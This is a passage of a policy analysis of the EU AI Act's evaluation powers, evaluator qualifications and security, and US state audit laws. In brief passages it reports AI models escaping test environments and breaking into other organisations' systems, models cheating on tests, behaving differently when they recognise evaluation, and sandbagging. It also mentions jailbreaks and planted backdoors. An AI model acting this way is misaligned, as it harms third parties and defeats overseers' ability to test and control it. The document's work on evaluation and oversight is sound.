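The Code doesn't clearly prevent this. It requires providers to test whether their safeguards work as planned, but Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify how closely the version outsiders test must match the one customers get. An evaluator could have four weeks with a helpful-only model and still know little about a filter the provider rebuilt in the last few days. A contract could reserve time for retesting after the final change.

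Providers also choose their evaluators. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, September 2026) reported, citing people who had spoken to the Financial Times, that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That refusal would not by itself break the Code, which requires qualified independent evaluators but doesn't entitle any particular one to access. Anthropic could still comply if it used another qualified evaluator or if one of the exceptions applied.

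The public may not learn which evaluator a provider used instead or what access that evaluator had. The full report to the AI Office must include these details, but the Code requires providers to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but can leave out how long the outside evaluators had the model and whether they could fine-tune it.

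## Evaluations by the European Commission itself

Under the Code, the provider chooses the outside evaluator and is the first to decide how much access is adequate. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and the Commission then decides what access they need. A regulation adopted in July 2026 sets out the details.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

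*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the answers to written requests for information under Article 91 are insufficient. For models with systemic risk, the Office can also run an evaluation to investigate those risks at EU level, particularly after the Act's scientific panel has sent it a formal warning called a qualified alert. In both cases the Office has to consult the AI Board but doesn't need its consent.

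How quickly the Office can act depends on which of the two grounds it uses. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that access to a model should be a last resort. That fits the compliance ground, where the Office must try written questions first. The risk ground has no such condition, so the Office could ask for access soon after an alert.

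The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to run the evaluation. The panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. CCIA Europe objected that panel members may not be impartial, because the panel also warns the Office about risks. For example, a member could support an alert and then run the test that shows whether it was justified.

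Article 92 allows access through APIs (interfaces that let software send requests to the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code shows how the provider trains and runs the model, but what the model can do depends mostly on its weights, the numbers set during training. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, so a provider could have argued that the Commission had no right to them.

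A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Before sending one, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, which could help the Office decide what to ask for. For example, if the provider mentions that its own team tested a helpful-only model, the Office can request the same version. The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice", and the Office has also held these with providers since 2025.

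### What access the Commission can demand

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, both of which were also in the draft. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also ask for API access, internal access, source code, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. This phrase probably covers reading and steering activations, although the regulation doesn't define it.

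Access can include everything the provider's employees have, and the regulation states that it is not limited to this. The Commission therefore wouldn't need an amendment if a new testing method required a new kind of access.

Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is the main limit on it. Testing whether a public chatbot gives instructions for a cyberattack might need only an API, while searching for a backdoor could justify asking for weights. The provider must give access to everything necessary for the evaluation's legal purpose, and the Commission makes the first judgement of what that includes.

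The rules also cover cases where the provider grants access that is too slow to use. The Commission's decision can set minimum speeds and volumes for the provider's interface, and the provider must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A strict cap on queries could breach this rule even if the provider had supplied the right version of the model.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) supported access to weights and asked for an explicit right to test the model both with and without its safety mitigations. The final text doesn't include this right, but the Commission could get much the same result by requesting employee-level access, if employees use a helpful-only version, or by obtaining the weights and training the model not to refuse. Uuk also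 wanted a rule that evaluations should last long enough for the model's complexity and risk. The regulation requires a deadline for granting access but sets no minimum testing period.

### Experts, logs and secrets

The Commission normally finds experts through a public call that lists the selection criteria. It can keep a standing list of suitable people and appoint from it without another selection round. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's procurement procedures.

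When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It also looks at contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months and at earlier evaluations for the Commission. A recent contract with a provider doesn't automatically exclude an expert. Uuk also asked for a 12-month ban on working for providers after an appointment, but the regulation doesn't include one. This leaves the risk that an expert is lenient with a future employer.

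Providers can raise concerns about an expert, but the regulation doesn't pause the evaluation while the Commission considers them. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, probably by mistake.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supported this power because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. CCIA Europe replied that providers need logs to protect their models from theft, as the Act requires, and proposed controlled test environments instead. The risk of theft without logs is greatest when an expert has access to the weights.

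The regulation doesn't expressly forbid providers from training on the Commission's test questions. If the logs stay on, the Commission would have to add such a ban to the conditions in its access decision.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. CCIA Europe also wanted them to delete the provider's information afterwards, but the regulation doesn't require it.

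### What changed from the draft

The Commission published the draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft's wording. The final text keeps the Commission's strongest access powers and gives providers somewhat better procedural protection than the draft did.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
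|---|---|---|
| Weights and hosting infrastructure | Included | Included |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not the limit |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No procedure | Reasoned observations |
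| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The Commission compromised on CCIA Europe's request for at least four weeks to answer. The association also argued that the Commission lacked the power to order interim measures against general-purpose models, but the Commission did not accept this. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

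### No rule on current methods

The regulation doesn't require the Commission or its experts to use state-of-the-art methods. Article 55 places that duty on providers, so an expert working for the Commission could use an outdated scaffold without breaching the regulation. A false negative could do more harm in a Commission evaluation than in a provider's own test, because people would reasonably treat the result as an official finding.

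The word "appropriate" in the regulation partly supports requiring current methods, because an evaluation that misses abilities any current method would find is hard to call appropriate. But the regulation doesn't define the word and uses it to limit what providers may do. The Commission can also ask for experience with current methods in its calls for experts.

The Commission has a practical reason to do so. If it relies on a test to justify a fine, the provider can challenge the method in its written reply. That would be easy if the expert had run each task only once with a poor scaffold, particularly if the provider's own team had done better work.

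### From a question to a fine

Suppose a hypothetical provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and reports that its new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The case could go like this:

1. **Request for information.** The AI Office asks who tested the model and with what access. The provider answers that an outside firm had the public version for four days.
2. **Structured dialogue.** The Office asks about internal tests. It learns that the provider's own team used a helpful-only version but kept few records.
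3. **Access request.** The Office consults the AI Board, and the Commission requests access on the compliance ground. Its decision asks for the helpful-only version and fine-tuning through an API within 15 working days. It also requires capacity for 200 million tokens a day and appoints an expert from the standing list.
4. **Evaluation.** The provider meets the deadline but caps usage at 20 million tokens a day. The expert's tests need 4 billion tokens, so they would take 200 days instead of 20.
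5. **Proceedings.** The Commission opens proceedings over the cap and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file.
6. **Fine.** If the Commission rejects the provider's defence, it can impose a fine of up to €600 million.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover above that. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million. The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

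A law-firm article published by Mondaq explains that a provider can be punished for obstructing an evaluation, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous for these penalties to apply. Without them, a provider with something to hide could be better off blocking an evaluation than letting its model fail.

If the provider lifts the cap and the expert finds that the model can carry out serious attacks, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A weak evaluation by the provider could also lead to a fine for breaching Article 55.

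The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each formal step, including a request for information or access, restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A provider therefore gains little by delaying, although a delay could still keep an untested model on the market.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies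 had been sent requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places her post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Some requests concerned copyright and training data, and others concerned safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the safety questions covered the access that providers give external evaluators and what providers do with the evaluators' recommendations. The answers could let the Office compare access across companies in detail for the first time. Much of this information is missing from public documents.

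ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's view that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The explicit duty is in the Code, not in the Act, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could dispute her reading.

Later requests focused on incidents in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Office asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

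In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had therefore not yet used Article 92 to evaluate either company's models, and it had not announced an evaluation of any other provider's model.

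The incidents also raise the question of how early the Commission can test a model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from development. If the exemption applied to models used only inside a company, the Commission might have to wait until release to evaluate them.

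The Commission is preparing to run its own tests. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments for the most advanced models. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The Commission uses this term for evaluations in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Such evaluators could follow a model through development, whereas experts appointed under Article 92 start work only after the Commission has decided to investigate.

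The call's questions cover what access these evaluators need and for how long, including access to training data, internal-only models and incident records. They also cover when a provider may delay or redact a report, who should settle disputes if an evaluator wants to widen the investigation, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade evaluators. The workshop won't create binding rules, but its stated subject is the state of the art in embedded evaluation, so its conclusions could influence what the Office expects from providers under the Code.

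## The skills and security required of evaluators

Before an outside evaluator fine-tunes a model or works with a helpful-only version, someone must decide whether the evaluator is competent and careful enough. Under the Code, the provider makes this decision first, using a short list of conditions. The AI Office wants to make these conditions more precise by scoring evaluators.

### What the Code requires

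Appendix 3.4 covers every evaluation team, including the provider's own. A team has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a test for biological weapons needs people who understand pathogens as well as people who can build a scaffold. The Code gives three indicative qualifications, any one of which can show relevant expertise:

- a doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
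- having developed a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method for the risk
- three years of work in a field directly relevant to the risk, or comparable experience from related fields if the field is new

Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and appropriate information security, and to agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

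None of the three qualifications shows that a person can use current methods. Someone who spent three years breaking into computer networks before 2023 meets the third, even if they have never built a scaffold for a language model. A provider could therefore hire a team that has the required qualifications but does not meet the state-of-the-art duty.

The security an evaluator needs depends more on its access than the skills it needs do. A firm that only queries a public model needs to do little more than handle its accounts and results carefully, while a firm that holds transcripts of a helpful-only model answering questions about pathogens needs much stronger security. The Code sets no security levels for evaluators, so a provider could reject a critical evaluator for weak security and accept a friendlier one with the same weaknesses.

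### The AI Office's scoring system

In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith wrote that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models. The AI Office addressed part of this problem at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected. Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations, such as red-teaming, uplift studies or white-box work, or a strong record of writing about how to govern evaluations. The requirements on evaluators would therefore apply to many of the people best placed to comment on them.

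The Office published its workshop report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the Office's proposal to score external evaluators on qualification and independence. Qualified evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to assess it, and independent evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested ways to score financial and management independence.

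Financial independence is hard to score because the provider often pays for the evaluation. A firm can afford to lose a provider that supplies 10% of its income, but not one that supplies 80%. Other ties don't appear in a firm's accounts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, for missing past consulting work and pending job offers. A scoring system based only on current contracts would also miss them.

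How a regulator combines scores also affects which evaluators it accepts. Suppose it scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Firm A gets 9 for qualification and 3 for independence, and firm B gets 6 for both. If the regulator adds the scores, the firms tie at 12. If it requires at least 5 on each, only firm B passes. Separate minimums make more sense here because expertise doesn't make up for a lack of independence. An expert who is afraid of losing a customer may find a serious problem but understate it.

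The workshop report is not binding and doesn't amend the Code. It sets out the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. Still, the Office assesses whether providers comply, so a provider that hires an evaluator with a poor score should expect questions. The Commission also links external evaluators to the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, which binds even providers that haven't signed the Code. If that reading holds, the scores could matter to them as well. As the Commission's June invitation made clear, the workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

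The Office is considering whether to require more proof of competence from evaluators with deeper access. In its November call for a workshop on embedded evaluators, who work inside a provider, it asks which qualifications they need beyond the July baseline. The European Commission also asks whether embedded work should have its own public qualification tiers. Possible safeguards include cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators so that they don't work with the same colleagues for years.

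One of the call's questions concerns confidential work. An evaluator's best work may be covered by an agreement that forbids describing it, but publishing methods helps an evaluator meet the Code's second qualification. The AI Office could check some of this work itself, since it already receives providers' full evaluation reports.

### What competent testing looks like

Governments have described good practice in more detail for one type of test, in which evaluators run existing question sets with automatic grading. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives guidance to outside evaluators who run these tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the US. The network completed the document, its first on best practice, around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according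 to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Under the guidance, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure, then choose a question set and check that it measures this. They should also check whether the set is saturated, meaning the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. A well-qualified team can easily get this wrong by reusing the test it is known for.

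Evaluators then tune their prompts and settings on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. The Network says that using the same questions for both is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator with 200 questions might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score.

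This split makes the score less precise. If the model gets about half the questions right, a score based on 46 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 points for all 200. An evaluator with a danger threshold of 50% could not tell a true 45% from a true 55%. The Network notes that the split percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. With a small set, an evaluator may do better to tune on fewer questions or write new ones.

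During the test, evaluators should start with small trial runs, compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones, keep full transcripts, and record the model version, every setting, and whether safeguards were on. They should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a badly configured or compressed copy of a model can perform worse than the original without any obvious sign. Reading transcripts can reveal that a model cheated, for example by finding a solution file someone left in the test environment. It can also reveal evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently, although a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it in the transcript.

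An evaluator that follows all of this guidance has shown that it can run a question set properly. But the guidance excludes red-teaming, agent tests, uplift studies and tests of what a model tends to do, and it doesn't cover evaluators' qualifications or information security. Evaluators therefore need to give further proof of skill for most tests that require fine-tuning or a helpful-only model.

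It also uses "best practice" differently from the Code, where the term means what providers accept. Governments wrote this text. Since the EU is a member of the network, the AI Office could reasonably cite it against an evaluator who tuned and scored on the same questions. Following it would not by itself show that a test was state of the art.

### The security risks of outside access

An evaluation could leak the provider's model or training methods, or the evaluator's test questions. In their paper on securing deeper evaluations, Tlaie and Farrell argue for safeguards that protect both sides.

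*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) concentrates on the provider's side. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation firms, and identifies seven kinds of risk.

| Risk | How it could arise in an evaluation |
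|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains a new model on the original's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model |
| Model manipulation | Someone who can change the model plants a backdoor or removes safeguards |
| Safety bypass | Someone uses a jailbreak to get harmful help from the model |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaves files or results unprotected |
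| Credential compromise | An attacker steals the evaluator's password or access key |
| Access persistence | The evaluator's account still works after the contract ends |

The cases in the report show that these risks are real, but few of them involve evaluators. For example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. The case closest to an evaluation happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to deny outsiders access through a controlled interface.

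Google has an interest in the subject because outsiders test its models. Even so, Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions and recommend matching protections to the risks of each evaluation. They also warn that shallow access is not always low-risk, because an attacker can use it as a first step towards something more serious.

The RUSI report borrows the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but defines them differently. It places system prompts and the model's raw written reasoning at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both at AL1. An evaluator with a contract for "AL1 access" could therefore end up without the written reasoning, so the contract should list each item.

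### Ways to grant access securely

Keeping the weights on the provider's servers removes the simplest way to steal a model. The evaluator works through an API, which can support fine-tuning as well as plain queries. The evaluator uploads examples and settings, the provider's machines train a copy of the model, and the evaluator can query that copy but not download it. The API can also return log-probabilities or the activations of a chosen layer.

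An API doesn't prevent distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. A provider can make distillation harder by capping usage, but a large cyber evaluation can need billions of tokens, so a cap low enough to hinder distillation would also stop the evaluation. A better approach is to agree on a token budget for the evaluation and investigate any use above it.

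Attackers could also steal an evaluator's access keys. In August 2025, attackers stole the keys that connected an AI chatbot to its business customers' data and used them to copy large amounts of it. A stolen evaluator key would be most dangerous if it gave access to a helpful-only model. Keys that expire after a few hours and work only on registered computers would limit the damage.

For the most sensitive access, a provider may require evaluators to work on its premises and use its machines. They can study the model's internals there without taking a copy away. Working on site takes longer because evaluators have to travel and set up their tools on unfamiliar systems, and it makes the tests easier for the provider to see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing an unnamed source, that measures under discussion included having AI company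 employees observe embedded evaluators. An observer who reads the test questions would undermine the Code's ban on analysing test runs. A contract could limit the observer to checking what evaluators take out of the room.

Secure enclaves can protect both sides' secrets at once. An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't normally read it. A test could work like this:

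1. The provider and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output, such as a score with a margin of error.
2. The processor loads the program and produces a digital fingerprint of it, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on.
4. The provider releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator releases the key to its encrypted questions.
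5. The program runs the test and outputs only the agreed results.

The signature proves which program ran, but not that the provider supplied the model customers will get. To prove that, the provider would also have to commit to a fingerprint of the weights and use it again at release. Researchers have found flaws in enclave hardware, so the protection isn't absolute.

Enclaves suit fixed tests much better than exploratory ones. A red-teamer needs to read each answer before deciding what to try next, which is impossible if the program outputs only a score. An enclave would be more useful for rerunning a secret question set after the provider's final changes to the model.

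### Permissions and logs

In any of these arrangements, the provider has to decide what each person can do. Hurel and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task needs. In a team of three, a virologist might query the helpful-only model, an engineer might upload examples for fine-tuning, and a third member might read activations but not change them. Someone who steals one account then gets only part of the team's access. The accounts should also close automatically when the evaluation ends.

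Strict permissions can hinder evaluations because evaluators often discover what access they need only after they start. In the lie-detection experiments, for instance, the most useful layer varied with the model and the kind of lie. If each extra permission takes a week to approve, an evaluator with 20 business days can request very few. The contract should set a short deadline for answering these requests and name someone who can settle disputes.

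Logs create a more direct conflict, because the provider needs them to notice misuse but the Code bans storing test runs without permission. One solution is for the provider to log only who connected, when, which functions they used and how much data they received. The evaluator keeps the full transcripts, which it needs anyway to check its results.

The provider may worry that a dishonest evaluator would alter the transcripts after an incident. To guard against this, the evaluator's software can send the provider a fingerprint of each transcript as the test runs. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, but it will no longer match if anyone changes a single word. Short questions need random text added first, since the provider could otherwise guess a question and check whether its fingerprint matches. An investigator both sides trust could then compare the transcripts with the fingerprints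 without showing the transcripts to the provider.

A provider can learn about an evaluator's work even from logs that record no content. If an evaluator runs 40 fine-tuning jobs in two days, the provider can guess that it is looking for hidden abilities. The evaluator's transcripts are also dangerous in themselves if they contain working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen. Good testing practice is to keep everything, which conflicts with the security practice of keeping as little as possible. An evaluator could store the dangerous transcripts offline and delete them on a date it agrees with the provider.

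The model itself can also cause a breach. Hurel and colleagues mention models that act against their developers' intentions but concentrate on risks from people, a focus that looks too narrow after the break-ins by AI models in summer 2026. An evaluator who gives a model hacking tools must be able to contain it, for instance by cutting off internet access unless the test needs it. The qualifications for testing agents should include this skill, which a doctorate in virology or a widely used question set would not demonstrate.

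### Should evaluators need accreditation?

Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of testing. The AI Act has a similar system for some high-risk AI products, whose makers need an assessment from a "notified body" designated by a member state. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) is working towards this status for biometric systems. Until it is designated, BSI can help companies prepare but can't issue the formal certificate. The Act has no equivalent system for evaluators of general-purpose models.

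The main argument for accreditation is that providers control who evaluates them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that external evaluators work without uniform rules and with an uneven balance of power between them and the companies they assess. With accreditation, a provider would find it harder to reject a qualified evaluator on vague security grounds, and could not present a weak test by an unqualified firm as an independent evaluation. Accreditation could also save time, because an evaluator would prove its security once instead of negotiating it with every provider.

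However, an accrediting body needs to know how to recognize a good evaluation. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If accreditation required particular methods, it would go out of date just as a fixed list of tests would, and evaluators would have a reason to keep using the old methods to stay accredited.

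Strict entry rules could also reduce the amount of outside testing. Suppose ten providers each release three models a year and each model needs outside tests for four risks, for a total of 120 evaluations. If 20 organisations qualify and each can do seven evaluations a year, they can do all 120. If a stricter rule leaves only ten organisations, they can do 70, and the other 50 have no evaluator. For those 50, providers could try to rely on the Code's exception for providers that search for a qualified evaluator but don't find one.

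Reuters reported that the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators also included barring a firm from working at two AI companies at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse. Applying the ban to individual staff instead of whole firms would reduce the field's capacity less.

A public list of qualified evaluators could also make the exception harder to misuse. At present, a provider can claim that it found nobody suitable, and the AI Office has to work out who was available. With a list, the Office could ask the listed evaluators whether the provider had contacted them and what terms it had offered. The list would need to show which risks and types of test each evaluator can handle, since a firm with excellent expertise in cyberattacks may know nothing about pathogens.

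Requirements that rise with access would avoid much of the shortage. A small university team with modest security could qualify to run black-box tests, while fine-tuning a helpful-only model would require tested containment and better protection of transcripts. Only evaluators who work with weights or inside the provider would need the strictest checks. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test can count as good practice, and the answer will affect how many small evaluators can meet even the lowest tier's requirements.

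An accrediting body could also test evaluators directly, by giving them a model with a planted behaviour and seeing whether they find it. This would measure current skill better than a doctorate or three years of experience. But the pass mark would be hard to set. In the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team misjudged most of the models. An exam modelled on that exercise might leave no evaluators accredited, while one that strict evaluators could pass might be too easy to show much about their skill.

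## What American audit laws require

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and its audits don't start until 2028. California has set up two systems for approving and registering auditors but doesn't require any AI company to hire one. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement before finalising their law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than any of the states and is the only one of these texts that would penalise auditors for using obsolete methods.

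### Auditing a company and testing its model

Most of the American rules concern compliance audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework. In the framework, the developer (the American term for the provider) explains how it will find and reduce catastrophic risks. These audits differ from model tests, which measure what a model can do.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking skills, have a senior manager review the score, and add safeguards if the score is above 50. The auditor reads the test report and the minutes of the review, checks the dates, and interviews the staff involved. The auditor finds that the test took place, the manager reviewed a score of 20, and the developer released the model a week later. The developer passes the audit, and the auditor didn't need to prompt the model or see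 its activations.

If the score of 20 came from a weak scaffold and a public version that refuses many requests, the model's real score could be 60. The developer would then have followed its framework and still released a model above the framework's threshold. To discover this, an auditor would have to rerun the test with better methods or know enough about testing to see from the records that the original test was weak.

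Compliance audits can find problems that model tests miss, such as a skipped safety review. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended.

How much technical work an audit involves depends partly on the framework's wording. If the developer promises "a cyber evaluation", the auditor only has to confirm that one took place, but a promise of state-of-the-art elicitation requires the auditor to know what that means and check whether the developer used it. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can make their audits easier to pass by promising less.

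### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The duty to follow a published framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor early that year would have little record of compliance to examine.

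Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This standard can change as auditing practice changes, but it doesn't clearly cover methods for testing models. An auditor could meet it by selecting records carefully and documenting every conclusion, without judging whether the developer's scaffold was out of date. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but the Act doesn't expressly require those experts to work on the audit.

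The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. This gives the auditor broad access to documents, but it is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor who wanted to run tests could cite the same section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because the audit covers compliance with the whole section. If a developer has published a claim that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, rerunning the developer's test may be the best way to check it. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so another auditor might be satisfied if the developer had some test results to rely on.

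A developer can make auditors read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't name anyone to settle disputes about access. An auditor who received too little information can disclose this in the audit report, which has to describe the methodology and the information reviewed. But the developer publishes the report and may redact trade secrets, and the state agency and attorney general receive the redacted version. If the developer treats its testing methods as a trade secret, the officials who enforce the law may not see that the tests were weak.

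No agency has express power to set audit methods. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency will produce an annual report that can recommend changes to the Act, but only legislators could adopt them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit.

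The Act deals with outside model testing only indirectly. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could report that these evaluators did very little. But if it commits to an outside test in its framework, it can be penalised for not running one.

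### California

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law states that no developer has to hire one.

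A developer might still hire an auditor to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it doesn't decide the case.

Applicants choose their own methods but must describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they plan to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess a model's risks and have enough technical staff. It can suspend or remove an IVO for failing to follow "appropriate standards". It must also regularly review and revise its criteria to reflect new technology and emerging best practices, so it can raise the standard for evaluators without new legislation. Each IVO reports on its methods every year, which would help the agency notice if one still relied on old tests.

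The law gives IVOs no right of access to a model. A developer could hire an approved organisation with excellent methods and still give it only a public version.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under that definition, a firm that only red-teams models wouldn't have to register.

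The digest lists duties for auditors, such as paying fees, signing their reports and avoiding conflicts of interest, but no test of technical skill. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the final digest doesn't include this ban. Registered auditors still have to negotiate access with each client.

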